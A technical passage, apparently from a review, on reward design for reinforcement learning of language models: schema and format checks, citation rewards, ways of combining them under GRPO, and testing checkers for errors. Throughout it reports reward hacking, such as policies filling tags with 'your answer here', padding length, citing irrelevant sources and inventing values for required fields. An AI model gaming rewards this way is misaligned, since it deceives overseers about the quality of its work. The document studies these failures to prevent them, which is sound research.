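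They combined this score with a learned reward model and trained two Llama models on about 37,000 schemas collected from public sources. The share of valid outputs on their test rose from 28.5% to 72.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.5% to 79.7% for the 8-billion one. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example outputs, reached 56.5% and 60.6%, and GPT-4o scored 61.1% without extra training. These tests mostly accept any content that fits the schema, so they barely measure whether the content is correct.

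The graded validator seems to have contributed less than the headline result suggests. In a shorter experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model, an all-or-nothing validator raised the score from 28.5% to 31.2%, and adding the graded validator raised it to 35.6%. The score reached 44.9% with the all-or-nothing validator when the model also wrote comments about the structure as it filled in each field. The gains were also uneven across other tasks. On a test of tool calls written in JSON, reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning for the larger model (70.1% against 52.7%) but worse for the smaller one (57.0% against 64.1%).

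### Rewards that mix form and content

Some rewards that look like schema checks measure more than the schema. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn manufacturing documents into records. Their main reward compares each output with a reference record:

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{fields with matching values}}{\text{all field names in either record}} + \frac{\text{shorter length}}{\text{longer length}}\right)$$

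A separate reward gives 1 if the output has the right tags around its reasoning and its answer, and 0 if not.

The length term is meant to encourage complete records, but a record of the right length with every value wrong still scores 0.5. As printed, the algorithm also compares only the outermost fields, so one wrong value inside a section makes the whole section count as a mismatch.

The trained model matched 62.4% of fields on average over about 6,500 test rows, compared with 42.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.4% for the much larger DeepSeek R1. It's hard to know how much of this lead came from the reward, because Agarwal and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 10,000 worked examples after GRPO and don't report results for either stage alone. The other models had no training on this kind of record.

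Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, did test the parts separately. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to write recipes as JSON, using five reward terms:

- 1 point if the output parses
- 1 point if it contains all the required field names
- up to 0.4 points for putting the JSON in a labeled code block
- up to 0.5 points for overlap with the words of a reference answer
- a deduction of 0.01 points if the length falls outside a set range

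They then removed some of the terms one at a time. Content accuracy in the table combines word overlap with a rating by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Qwen3-4B | Parses | Structural accuracy | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 65.4% | 80.0% |
| All five reward terms | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Without the parsing term | 68.3% | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Without the required fields term | 90.5% | 45.6% | 85.0% |
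| Without the code block term | 88.2% | 87.1% | 84.2% |

Without the term for required fields, the policy kept writing valid JSON but left out parts of the recipe, such as the steps. A reward for parsing therefore can't replace one that tests completeness. Content accuracy hardly changed, whichever term was removed.

Without the parsing term, 85.2% of outputs counted as structurally accurate but only 68.3% parsed, so at least 16.9% counted as accurate even though they couldn't be parsed. This is probably because the formula for required fields checks only whether the field names appear somewhere in the output.

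A well-formed recipe with entirely wrong content would score 2.4 of the 2.9 available points. The damage is limited because once all the rollouts in a group are well formed, the 2.4 points cancel out and only the content term separates them. This fits what Hu and Wu saw: the parsing score rose during the first 100 steps and the content score rose afterwards. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) avoids the problem by multiplying the score for form by the score for content, so a well-formed output with entirely wrong content scores zero.

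### Constrained decoding

A developer can also make malformed output impossible with constrained decoding. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and sampling one. In constrained decoding, a program sets the probability of every token that could not continue a valid record to zero before the sampling. After `"collapsed":` in the Tay Bridge record, the model could write digits but not "December".

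A reward for validity then carries no information, so the developer can drop the term and spend the reward on content.

Constrained decoding did little to improve content accuracy in two comparisons. When Hu and Wu applied the constrained decoding tool Outlines to Qwen3-4B, every output parsed, and content accuracy was 79.5%, about the same as after supervised fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues had three models fill records from meeting transcripts, with and without the provider enforcing the schema. Enforcement changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

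Their test also shows that enforcing a schema doesn't guarantee that every record will pass it. With enforcement on, the share of GPT-5.4's records that passed fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. They don't explain the fall. Some records may have hit the limit of 2,048 tokens and broken off before the closing brace. Or the provider may enforce only part of the schema language, since *LLMStructBench* (2026) notes that support for advanced features differs substantially between tools.

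Reports disagree on how constrained decoding affects speed. Outlines slowed generation from about 91 tokens per second to 15 in Hu and Wu's setup, while *LLMStructBench* cites an earlier benchmark in which constrained decoding could make generation faster. A reward for form remains useful when the deployed model will run without constraints, or when a decoder can't easily enforce the required structure.

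### Required elements in prose

Much of the structure that rewards check is in prose. A reward may require certain headings, a length within set limits, or tags that separate the reasoning from the answer. The reward in *DR Tulu* includes a format term of this general kind. Programs usually check tags with pattern matching. The pattern in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) requires a reasoning block that contains the chart's type and a data table, followed by an answer block. A separate term gives 1 if the reasoning is within a set length range and 0 otherwise.

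Length is the easiest of these to fake. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), which also trains models to read charts, the policy exploited the length reward early in training. To prevent this, the paper gives half the reward from 100 tokens, the full reward only above a higher limit, and no reward for outputs with more than five line breaks in a row.

Tags can be in place while the text inside them does the wrong job. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, worked with multiple-choice medical questions, for which models had to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. Earlier research had found models stating the answer in the reasoning block without any reasoning, or writing their reasoning before the block began. The new reward subtracts a penalty for each:

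$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{early}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{preamble}}$$

The answer term is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both the answer and the format are wrong. To detect early answers, a small model converts the reasoning block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program compares this list with those for phrases such as "the correct answer is" and uses the highest similarity as the penalty if it exceeds a threshold. The preamble penalty is a fixed amount for writing too many words before the reasoning block.

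Suppose a response states the right answer with no reasoning, and its similarity to a listed phrase is 0.7. It earns 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. An honest attempt that reaches the wrong answer earns 0, so skipping the reasoning is still rewarded whenever it doesn't make the answer less accurate.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 questions from the same exam collection and 200 from another.

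| Model | Same collection: accuracy | Violations | Other collection: accuracy | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama, with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen, before training | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen, without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen, with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

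The penalties worked well for Qwen, but Llama trained with them broke the format more often than it had before any training. On the unfamiliar questions, it also did worse on both measures than the version trained without penalties. The program counted violations with the same phrase list and word limit that it used for the penalties, so even Qwen's improvement may come partly from avoiding the listed phrases in its reasoning blocks. Fifteen human raters preferred the penalized Llama's responses to the untrained Llama's, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

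### Valid records with nothing in them

The crudest way to pass a structural check is to leave the template unfilled. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a policy that was supposed to propose scientific ideas but learned to write "your answer here" between its tags. The judge, which had the abstract of a real paper as a reference, filled in the missing idea itself, found that the idea matched the abstract, and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data) and was close to 1 by the eleventh. The researchers discovered the problem by reading top-scoring outputs and fixed it by changing the judge.

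Empty fields are a less noticeable form of the same failure. In *VAREX* (2026), which tests data extraction from documents, two small models returned the right structure but had empty-field rates of 52% and 27%. A schema can prevent this by setting a minimum length for strings and lists, but this also gives the model an incentive to invent content.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured how strong that incentive is. Thirteen models were asked to describe how people had reacted to a social media post. They saw the post and its counts of 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, so the right response was that there was not enough information to tell. Usman varied only the answer format: prose, JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence", and JSON that required a definite value in every field.

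| Model | Invented a reaction: prose | JSON with a way out | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weights models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Haiku scored 0% in the last column because all 40 of its responses broke the format, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. A reward that tested only the schema would give Haiku 0 for these responses and GPT-5.5 full marks for every invented answer, so training on that reward would teach a model to stop refusing.

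The type of field also affected whether models invented content. Usman also used support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it invented one in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model could write "no quote available". The posts and tickets are artificial, and most of the open models are small, so the exact rates may not transfer to other tasks.

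### Allowing "unknown" and asking for a source

The obvious repair is to make "unknown" a valid value in every field whose answer might be missing from the source. GPT-5.5 stopped inventing reactions as soon as it had that option. As with the choice between citing and omitting references, the reward also has to make the option worth taking. Suppose a correct value earns 1, "unknown" earns *u*, and a wrong value costs *w*. A policy that is right with probability *p* gains more by answering only if

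$$p > \frac{u + w}{1 + w}$$

If "unknown" and wrong values both earn 0, guessing is never worse than answering "unknown". If a correct value earns 1 and a wrong one earns -1, the policy should give a value only when it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong value earns -3, it should do so only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Some training prompts should have sources that contain the value, and "unknown" should count as an error on those prompts. Otherwise a policy that always answers "unknown" would look perfectly honest.

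To tell wrong values from correct ones without a reference record, the schema can require a source for each field:

```json
"cause": {
  "value": "storm",
  "source": "S3",
  "quote": "collapsed in a storm on 28 December 1879"
}
```

The citation and support checks can then run on each field. If the value were "fire", the record would still match the schema but fail the support check. A rule linking the fields can require the source and quotation to be empty when the value is "unknown", and require a real quotation otherwise.

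These measures may not be enough for a small model. In another of Usman's tests, five open models generated output under constrained decoding that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field. In about 200 trials, they never used either one for the overall reaction, its themes or the sample quotation. A developer starting from such a model would probably have to fine-tune it on examples that answer "unknown" before GRPO could reinforce that answer.

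## Combining the checks with the judge's score

GRPO needs a single number for each rollout, but the checks produce a verdict on every claim, the share of citations that resolve, and a pass or fail for the structure, and the judge adds a score. How a developer combines these can matter as much as the checks themselves. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent with the same citation check under two formulas. Compared with training without the check, one formula raised average accuracy by about eight points and the other lowered it by about one and a half. The formulas differed only in whether wrong answers could earn credit for their citations.

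### From claim verdicts to a citation score

The developer has to turn the claim verdicts into one number before combining them with the judge's score. Citation recall measures how well the cited sources support a claim, and citation precision measures whether those sources are relevant to it. F1 combines the two as 2*rp*/(*r* + *p*), where *r* is recall and *p* is precision, and is 0 if either is 0.

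The reward in *DR Tulu* uses all three for every claim. A judge reads the claim together with all the passages it cites. Recall is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, while precision is 1 if the passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't. An uncited claim automatically gets a precision of 1. Its recall is 0 if the judge decides that it needs a citation, and 1 if not. The citation reward is then

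$$R_{\text{citation}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,\frac{\text{cited identifiers that resolve}}{\text{all cited identifiers}}$$

where the first term averages F1 over all the claims. The second term counts each identifier once, and it is 0 if the answer cites nothing.

Suppose an answer has five claims:

| Claim | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites S1, which fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
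| Cites S3, which partly supports it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Cites S9, which doesn't exist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited, but needs a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, and needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average F1 is 0.533, and two of the three identifiers resolve, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.533 + 0.4 × 0.667 = 0.587.

Precision hardly affects this score. A passage that even partly supports a claim is almost always relevant to it, and an irrelevant passage almost always gives a recall of 0, which makes F1 zero whatever the precision. In effect, F1 is recall with the credit for partial support raised from 0.5 to 0.667. Because the judge scores a claim's passages together, useless citations next to a good one don't lower precision.

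The second term has a larger effect, which isn't always good. The reward would rise to 0.72 if the policy deleted the citation to S9, which seems fair, but also if it replaced S9 with any real identifier, however irrelevant. If every claim in an answer needs a source and the answer cites nothing, adding a citation to one irrelevant passage from the store raises the reward from 0 to 0.4. An answer in which no sentence needs a citation earns 0.6, slightly more than the example. The citation reward therefore isn't enough by itself, and *DR Tulu* uses it alongside a judge's score for content. The judge bases this score on a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it applies one at a time, and the training code keeps updating the list.

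Two rewards that take less compute score the form of the rollout. The format reward gives 0.5 for a final answer inside the required tags, 0.3 for at least one tagged citation and 0.2 for at least one search query. It doesn't check whether the citation matches a source, so an answer citing only S9 could get full marks. The search reward is the number of searches divided by three, capped at 1.

### Sums, products and gates

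The next decision is how much a low citation score should lower the reward for an answer that the judge scores highly. Suppose answer A gets 0.9 from the judge and 0.2 from the citation check, perhaps because it is fluent but has few supported claims. Answer B is duller but well sourced, and gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Way of combining | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
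| Sum, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.66 | A |
| Sum, weighted 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | B |
| Judge minus a penalty of 0.5 × (1 − check) | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.54 | B |
| Gate: judge's score if the check is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.60 | B |

A sum allows good writing to compensate for bad sources. With these scores, A wins whenever the judge's weight is above 0.7, so adding a citation check with a weight of 0.2 may rarely change which answer wins. A penalty proportional to the failures is equivalent to a sum. A product or a gate prevents this, since a score near 0 on the check brings the whole reward down.

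A strict gate is risky if the check makes mistakes. Suppose a support checker wrongly fails 10% of good claims, and its errors are independent. If a gate requires every claim to pass, an answer with ten good claims would get through only about 35% of the time. If the fraction of claims that pass were instead added to the score with a weight of 0.2, the same errors would lower the score by 0.02 on average. Gates work better for checks that almost never fail a good output, such as parsing a record or looking up an identifier in a closed store. For a support checker, it is safer to use a sum, or a gate with a threshold low enough to allow for the checker's errors.

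Like any all-or-nothing reward, a gate also gives no training signal when every rollout in a group fails, whereas a sum would still reinforce the rollouts with better content. This is a good reason to fine-tune the policy on the required format before applying a strict gate.

### What GRPO does to the weights

The weights in a sum don't determine how much each part influences training. For a judge's score *J* and a check score *C*, with weights *w_J* and *w_C*, the advantage of rollout *i* is

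$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{w_J(J_i-\bar J) + w_C(C_i-\bar C)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

The bars are group averages, and *R* is the combined reward. If every rollout passes the check, *Cᵢ* equals the average and the second part of the numerator disappears. The standard deviation of *R* is then just *w_J* times the standard deviation of *J*, so *w_J* cancels as well:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{J_i-\bar J}{\mathrm{std}(J)}$$

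This is the same advantage the judge's score would have given alone. For example, if the judge gives four rollouts 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. If all four also pass a check, the advantages stay the same whether the check's weight is 0.2 or 0.9. Multiplying the judge's score by the check score also leaves the advantages unchanged, as long as the shared check score isn't 0.

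A check with a small weight can still have a large effect on which rollouts are favored. Suppose the judge gives four rollouts 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76, and only the first and third pass the check. With weights of 0.8 for the judge and 0.2 for the check, the rewards are 0.76, 0.58, 0.79 and 0.61. Only the two rollouts that pass end up above average, because the check's scores differ by 1 and the judge's differ by at most 0.06. A developer who wants to know how much a check matters should therefore consider its weight and measure how much its scores vary within groups.

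*DR Tulu* reports that its format reward reached 1.0 early in training and contributed little after that. Such a check can still help if the policy later starts dropping its answer tags. If one rollout out of eight lacks them, it will score below the others and training will discourage the omission. Once every rollout passes, a check that takes a lot of compute is harder to justify keeping than one that takes almost none.

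By the same algebra, a reward of +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure gives the same advantages as a reward of 1 and 0. A penalty changes the advantages only when there is a third outcome, such as citing nothing under Goyal's reward.

### Adding check scores to a reward model

RewardAgent, the system that Peng and colleagues built on an ordinary reward model, uses the simplest formula. It adds the reward model's score to the scores of the checks that apply to the prompt:

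$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i\in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here *x* is the instruction, *y* is the answer, *r*_RM is the reward model's score and *aᵢ* is the score of check *i*. A language model called the router reads the instruction and selects the set of checks, *Aₓ*, from two available checks, one for facts and one for hard constraints. The constraint score is the share of constraints that the answer satisfies. All the weights are 1.0.

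On benchmarks where a system must pick the better of two answers, picking the answer with the higher sum was correct 72.5% of the time overall, compared with 56.5% for the reward model alone. GPT-4o mini, which ran the checks, scored only 45.9% as a judge. The best single model in the comparison, DeepSeek-R1, scored 69.1%.

To find out where the improvement came from, Peng and colleagues replaced each check with a single score from GPT-4o mini. The pairs in RM-Bench and JudgeBench test factual correctness. IFBench, which they built, has 444 pairs in which one answer breaks at least one constraint.

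| Version of RewardAgent | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 73.1% | 68.2% | 75.5% |
| Direct score in place of the fact check | 54.0% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| Direct score in place of the constraint check | 74.7% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Direct scores in place of both | 55.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Most suitable check chosen by hand | 76.7% | 70.1% | 77.5% |

Each check helped mainly with the kind of error it was designed to find. Adding another judge's general opinion was a poor substitute for the checks, even though the same model produced both.

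The last row shows that including an unsuitable check in the sum does harm. The effect was much larger in a version that used small open models for the checks. On JudgeBench, that version chose correctly 52.9% of the time when the router selected the checks and 73.1% when the researchers selected them. A developer with one kind of task can avoid this by setting the list of checks in advance.

The checks also helped when Peng and colleagues used the scores for training. They sampled eight answers for each of 20,000 instructions from a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. The model's score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA fell from 54.8% to 51.6% when they chose the pairs using the reward model alone, but rose to 55.3% when they used the sum. So for facts, the checks mainly prevented the damage that the reward model's preferences would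 have caused. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows constraints, the score rose from 43.3% to 52.7% with the reward model alone and to 58.2% with the sum. Because the pairs were selected only once, these results don't show how the sum would hold up as a GRPO reward.

### Showing the results to the judge

A developer can also put the check's findings in the judge's prompt and use the judge's score alone, rather than adding a separate score for the check. RewardAgent's fact check works partly like this. A model finds the factual differences between two answers, writes queries about them, and collects evidence from a search engine or its own memory. It then scores both answers using this evidence. On RM-Bench, this procedure scored 19 points higher than asking the same model for a score directly. That result is from a version that used only the model's memory, so the improvement came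 from the procedure, not new information.

A judge with the evidence in its prompt can take context into account. A missing source for the main conclusion should lower the score more than a missing source for an aside, but a fixed formula such as *DR Tulu*'s gives both the same weight. However, the developer no longer controls the weight when the judge sets it. Even with evidence that S9 doesn't exist, a judge might still give the answer 0.9 because it is well written. The policy's text is in the same prompt, so the policy could also learn to write excuses that the judge accepts. It is probably safer to use a programmed gate for plain failures and show the judge only the findings that need interpretation.

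Cost is another obstacle in GRPO. RewardAgent's fact check compares two answers at a time, and a group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs.

### A bonus for correct answers only

When the right answer is known, the developer can withhold the reward for good citations unless the answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues developed this approach for agents that search the web to answer questions with several hidden steps. They call the citation check CaRR (Citation-aware Rubric Rewards) and the training method C-GRPO.

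A question of this kind might be "Who designed the bridge that opened in 1878 and collapsed in a storm the following year?" Before training, a language model splits it into three statements:

- The bridge opened in 1878.
- The bridge collapsed in a storm in 1879.
- The designer designed the bridge.

"The bridge" and "the designer" are placeholders for names the agent must find. A statement counts only if the agent's final response gives those names, the pages the response cites support the statement, and a chain of supported statements links it to the final answer.

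Suppose the agent correctly answers "Thomas Bouch" and names the first Tay Bridge, but cites only a page that gives the two dates. The page supports the first two statements, but nothing connects them to Bouch, so the citation score is 0 out of 3. If the agent also cited a page naming the designer, all three statements would count. The connection requirement prevents the agent from getting credit for facts unrelated to its answer. The program reads at most 20 cited addresses, to prevent the agent from citing huge numbers of pages.

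The reward for a rollout is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,O + \alpha\,O\,\hat{C}$$

where *O* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and *Ĉ* is the citation score divided by the highest citation score in the group. With α at 0.3, a wrong answer earns 0 however good its citations are. A correct answer earns 0.7 without any supported statements, and up to 1 with them. Because *Ĉ* is relative, a rollout that supports two statements out of ten can still earn the full bonus if no other rollout in its group did better. Rollouts with format errors, or that exceed the limits on length or tool calls, earn 0, so the method also includes a gate.

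Zhang and colleagues tested the trained agents on four benchmarks of difficult search questions. The figures below are the 4-billion-parameter model's averages across the four benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 30.3% |
| Correct answer only | 28.7% |
| Bonus for correct answers, α = 0.1 | 30.8% |
| Bonus for correct answers, α = 0.3 | 36.6% |
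| Bonus for correct answers, α = 0.5 | 32.4% |
| Bonus for correct answers, no connection requirement | 31.9% |
| Citation credit for all rollouts | 27.1% |

In the last row, wrong answers could also earn the citation part of the reward, which made the formula an ordinary weighted sum. The result was worse than with no citation check, again because rewards are compared within groups. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, one is correct, three are wrong, and four ran over the length limit and earned 0. If the four finished rollouts have equally good citations, the correct one earns 1 and the wrong ones earn 0.3. The group average is about 0.24, so the three wrong answers get positive advantages and the policy becomes more likely to repeat them. With the conditional bonus, the wrong answers earn 0, which is below the group average of 0.125. Zhang and colleagues note that groups with few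 correct or many overlong rollouts are common early in training.

Rewarding only correct answers had a different problem. These tests let the agent use up to 128,000 tokens of text, twice the training limit. This reward had improved the model at the training limit, but at the higher limit it left the model slightly worse than before. The agents had learned to answer from the last few clues in a question without checking the others, which saves space but fails on harder questions. With the bonus, the agents made more tool calls as training progressed and checked more of the clues. A 30-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern and scored 6.0 points higher on average with the bonus than with the reward for correct answers alone.

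Even so, the larger model's citations remained incomplete. On a set of questions that all the agents had solved, it supported and connected an average of 5.2 statements out of 10.1, compared with 4.0 after training on correct answers alone. The judge and a human reviewer agreed on whether a statement was supported for 95.1% of 164 statements, but the statements came from only ten rollouts by a model that had not yet trained against the judge.

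The bonus depends on knowing the right answer, and a research report usually has no single right answer. A developer could give the bonus when a judge's score passes a threshold, but the judge's mistakes would then affect which rollouts qualify. Training on short questions may still help with longer ones. On DeepResearch Bench, which scores open-ended reports, the larger model scored 42.0 after training with the bonus and 39.3 after training on correct answers alone.

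### Requiring good citations and a good answer

A related approach sets one threshold for the citations and another for the answer, and requires a rollout to meet both. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models that write a cited answer, review their own citations, and then write a corrected version. In the review, the model labels each citation as correct, mismatched (the source doesn't support the sentence) or irrelevant to the question.

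The reward has parts for each stage. For the first draft, it is +1 if citation F1 is at least 0.7 and the match with a reference answer is at least 0.4, and −1 if either falls short. For the review, it is the share of citations labeled correctly minus the share labeled wrongly, judged against labels from AlignScore and a relevance model. The corrected answer is scored like the draft, but with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.45. A final part gives +1 if the correction is at least as good as the draft on both measures, and −1 if it isn't.

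An answer can't make up for missing content with perfect citations, or the other way round. But the thresholds are coarse. A corrected answer with a citation F1 of 0.79 gets the same −1 as one with 0.10, and that part of the reward doesn't encourage an improvement from 0.80 to 0.95. The reward for improvement is also generous, since a model that copies its draft unchanged gets +1.

The best 7-billion-parameter model's results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, are below. CaLF is an earlier method that trains a model on its own well-cited answers, and GPT-4 is the 2023 version with two examples in its prompt.

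| System | Citation F1 | Expected facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.9 | 41.3% |
| CaLF | 81.5 | 41.7% |
| FineRef, first draft | 77.4 | 38.6% |
| FineRef, corrected answer | 84.9 | 43.1% |

*FineRef* claims an improvement of up to 18% over GPT-4 in citation F1, which is a relative figure. The difference is 13 points. The first drafts were worse than CaLF's answers on both measures, so FineRef's lead depends on the second attempt, which takes extra computing time for every answer. (The row for first drafts comes from a separate analysis in which the corrected answers scored 84.7.)

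Reinforcement learning accounts for part of the gain. Without that stage, citation F1 was 4.6 points lower and the share of expected facts was 2.6 points lower. Removing only the part of the reward for improvement lowered them by 3.6 and 1.4 points. These tests show that the reward worked as a whole, but none compares the double threshold with a weighted sum, so they don't show that thresholds were the best way to combine its parts.

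An entailment model other than AlignScore provided the final citation scores. This makes the evaluation more convincing because it is less likely that the policy had merely learned AlignScore's weaknesses.

### When the citation reward made no difference

*DR Tulu* reports less encouraging results. After 650 training steps with the citation reward, it split the run into two branches. One kept the reward until step 1,300 and the other dropped it, with all other settings the same.

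| Steps 650 to 1,300 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the citation reward | 42.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Without it | 44.7 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The branch without the reward did slightly better on average, and the developers concluded that the rubric score produced most of the improvement from training. In the main run, they also turned off the citation reward at step 650, because it had converged and its many judge calls slowed training dramatically. Each step had eight rollouts for each of 32 prompts, and the finished model's answers on SQAv2, a set of questions about scientific literature, contained about 36 citations on average. At that rate, judging recall and precision separately for each citation would need more than 18,000 verdicts per step.

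Both branches started from a model that had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the comparison shows only that *continuing* the reward for another 650 steps didn't help. That result would be expected from the algebra of GRPO if nearly all the rollouts in a group had similar citation scores by then. The comparison can't show what would have happened if the model had never trained with the reward.

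The average is also a weak measure of citation quality. Of the four benchmarks, only SQAv2 gives citations a large role, with citation precision and recall making up two of its four measures. If both had fallen by ten points, the SQAv2 score would have dropped by five points and the average by only 1.25. The nearly equal SQAv2 scores suggest that citation quality didn't fall sharply, although better content could hide a small decline. With one run per branch, a difference of 0.6 points could easily be noise.

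Both branches also kept the rubric score, whose criteria can cover citations. One kind of criterion penalizes copying retrieved text word for word to increase citation precision. Dropping the citation reward therefore didn't remove every incentive that affected how the policy cited.

The strongest evidence that the citation reward still had a purpose is that the developers turned it back on later in the main run, for steps 3,350 to 4,000, because citation performance had dropped. In total, the reward was active for 1,300 of the 4,000 steps, in two periods. By the end, citation precision on SQAv2 was 90.5, up from 65.3 before reinforcement learning, and recall was 71.6, up from 51.6. The experiment doesn't separate the citation reward's contribution to those gains from the rubric's.

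The policy may have learned to cite fairly quickly and then slowly lost some of the habit when nothing in the reward tested citation directly. If so, a developer can save money by turning off an expensive check once its scores stop varying within groups, but should keep running it on a small sample of rollouts to see when it is needed again.

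## Testing the checks before training

No matter how a developer combines a check with the judge's score, the check's mistakes become part of the reward. The developer can measure many of these mistakes before training by running the check on outputs that people have already labeled.

### Counting the errors

Suppose two people read 500 sentences with their citations and agree that the source supports the sentence in 400 cases and doesn't in 100. The support checker fails 40 of the 400 good citations, a false-negative rate of 10%, and passes 5 of the 100 bad ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. Its accuracy of 91% is less informative, because a checker that passed every citation would score 80%.

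*HALLMARK*, a test set of 2,526 references, treats a flagged reference as the positive result, so its "false positive" is a genuine reference that the checker rejects. In a reward, the same mistake is a false negative because passing is the positive result.

Developers need to measure both false positives and false negatives, since it's hard to guess which way a check will err. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports that rules for comparing answers mostly err by rejecting good ones, while judges mostly err by accepting bad ones. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, a rule had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. But one reward model had 39.2% false negatives and only 2.0% false positives.

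Sampling outputs by the checker's verdict saves labeling work, but it doesn't give these rates directly. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes an audit of 75 references that a checker had confirmed and 75 that it had called hallucinated. A model with web search found that all of the first group and eight of the second were real, so 10.7% of the rejections were mistakes. The false-negative rate also depends on how many references the checker rejects. At that error rate, if the checker rejects 200 of 1,000 references and every pass is correct, it wrongly rejects about 21 of 821 genuine references, or 2.6%. If it rejects 800, it wrongly rejects about 85 of 285, or 30%.

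A developer could easily estimate a citation check's false negatives by running it on references from before 2022 and counting nearly every failure as a false negative. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) compares the references in scientific papers with citation databases. The share without a match was fairly stable through late 2022 and then rose sharply, so the paper treats the earlier level as the matching procedure's own error rate. Testing on old references doesn't measure false positives, and the estimate may be off if the policy formats its references differently.

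### How many cases are enough

If a check makes errors at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of *n* cases finds no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

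| Cases without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 25% |
| 75 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Goyal's verifier accepted none of at most 12 invented references, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 22%. If a test does find errors, the developer should report an interval for the error rate. For example, eight mistakes in 75 cases are consistent with a rate of roughly 5% to 20%.

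Only cases where the error could occur count towards *n*, so bounding the false-positive rate at 1% takes 300 outputs that should fail. If 80% of the policy's outputs should fail, a random sample of 375 contains about 300 that should fail but only about 75 that should pass.

The cases also have to be independent, and rollouts for the same prompt usually aren't. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight rollouts, although shared difficulty may explain part of that correlation. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 7 × 0.53, or about 4.7, so 300 outputs in groups of eight count as only about 64 independent cases, and the bound rises from 1% to 4.7%. Taking one rollout from each of 300 prompts avoids the problem.

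### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a share *q* of the policy's outputs should pass. The check passes a fraction 1 − FN of those, and a fraction FP of the others, so the observed pass rate is

$$(1-\text{FN})\,q + \text{FP}\,(1-q) = \text{FP} + (1-\text{FN}-\text{FP})\,q$$

With the example's rates, FP = 0.05 and FN = 0.10, the observed rate is 0.05 + 0.85*q*, where *q* is the true rate. If the true rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the observed rate rises from 0.22 to 0.56. The higher true rate still gives the higher observed rate, but the check shows only 85% of the improvement.

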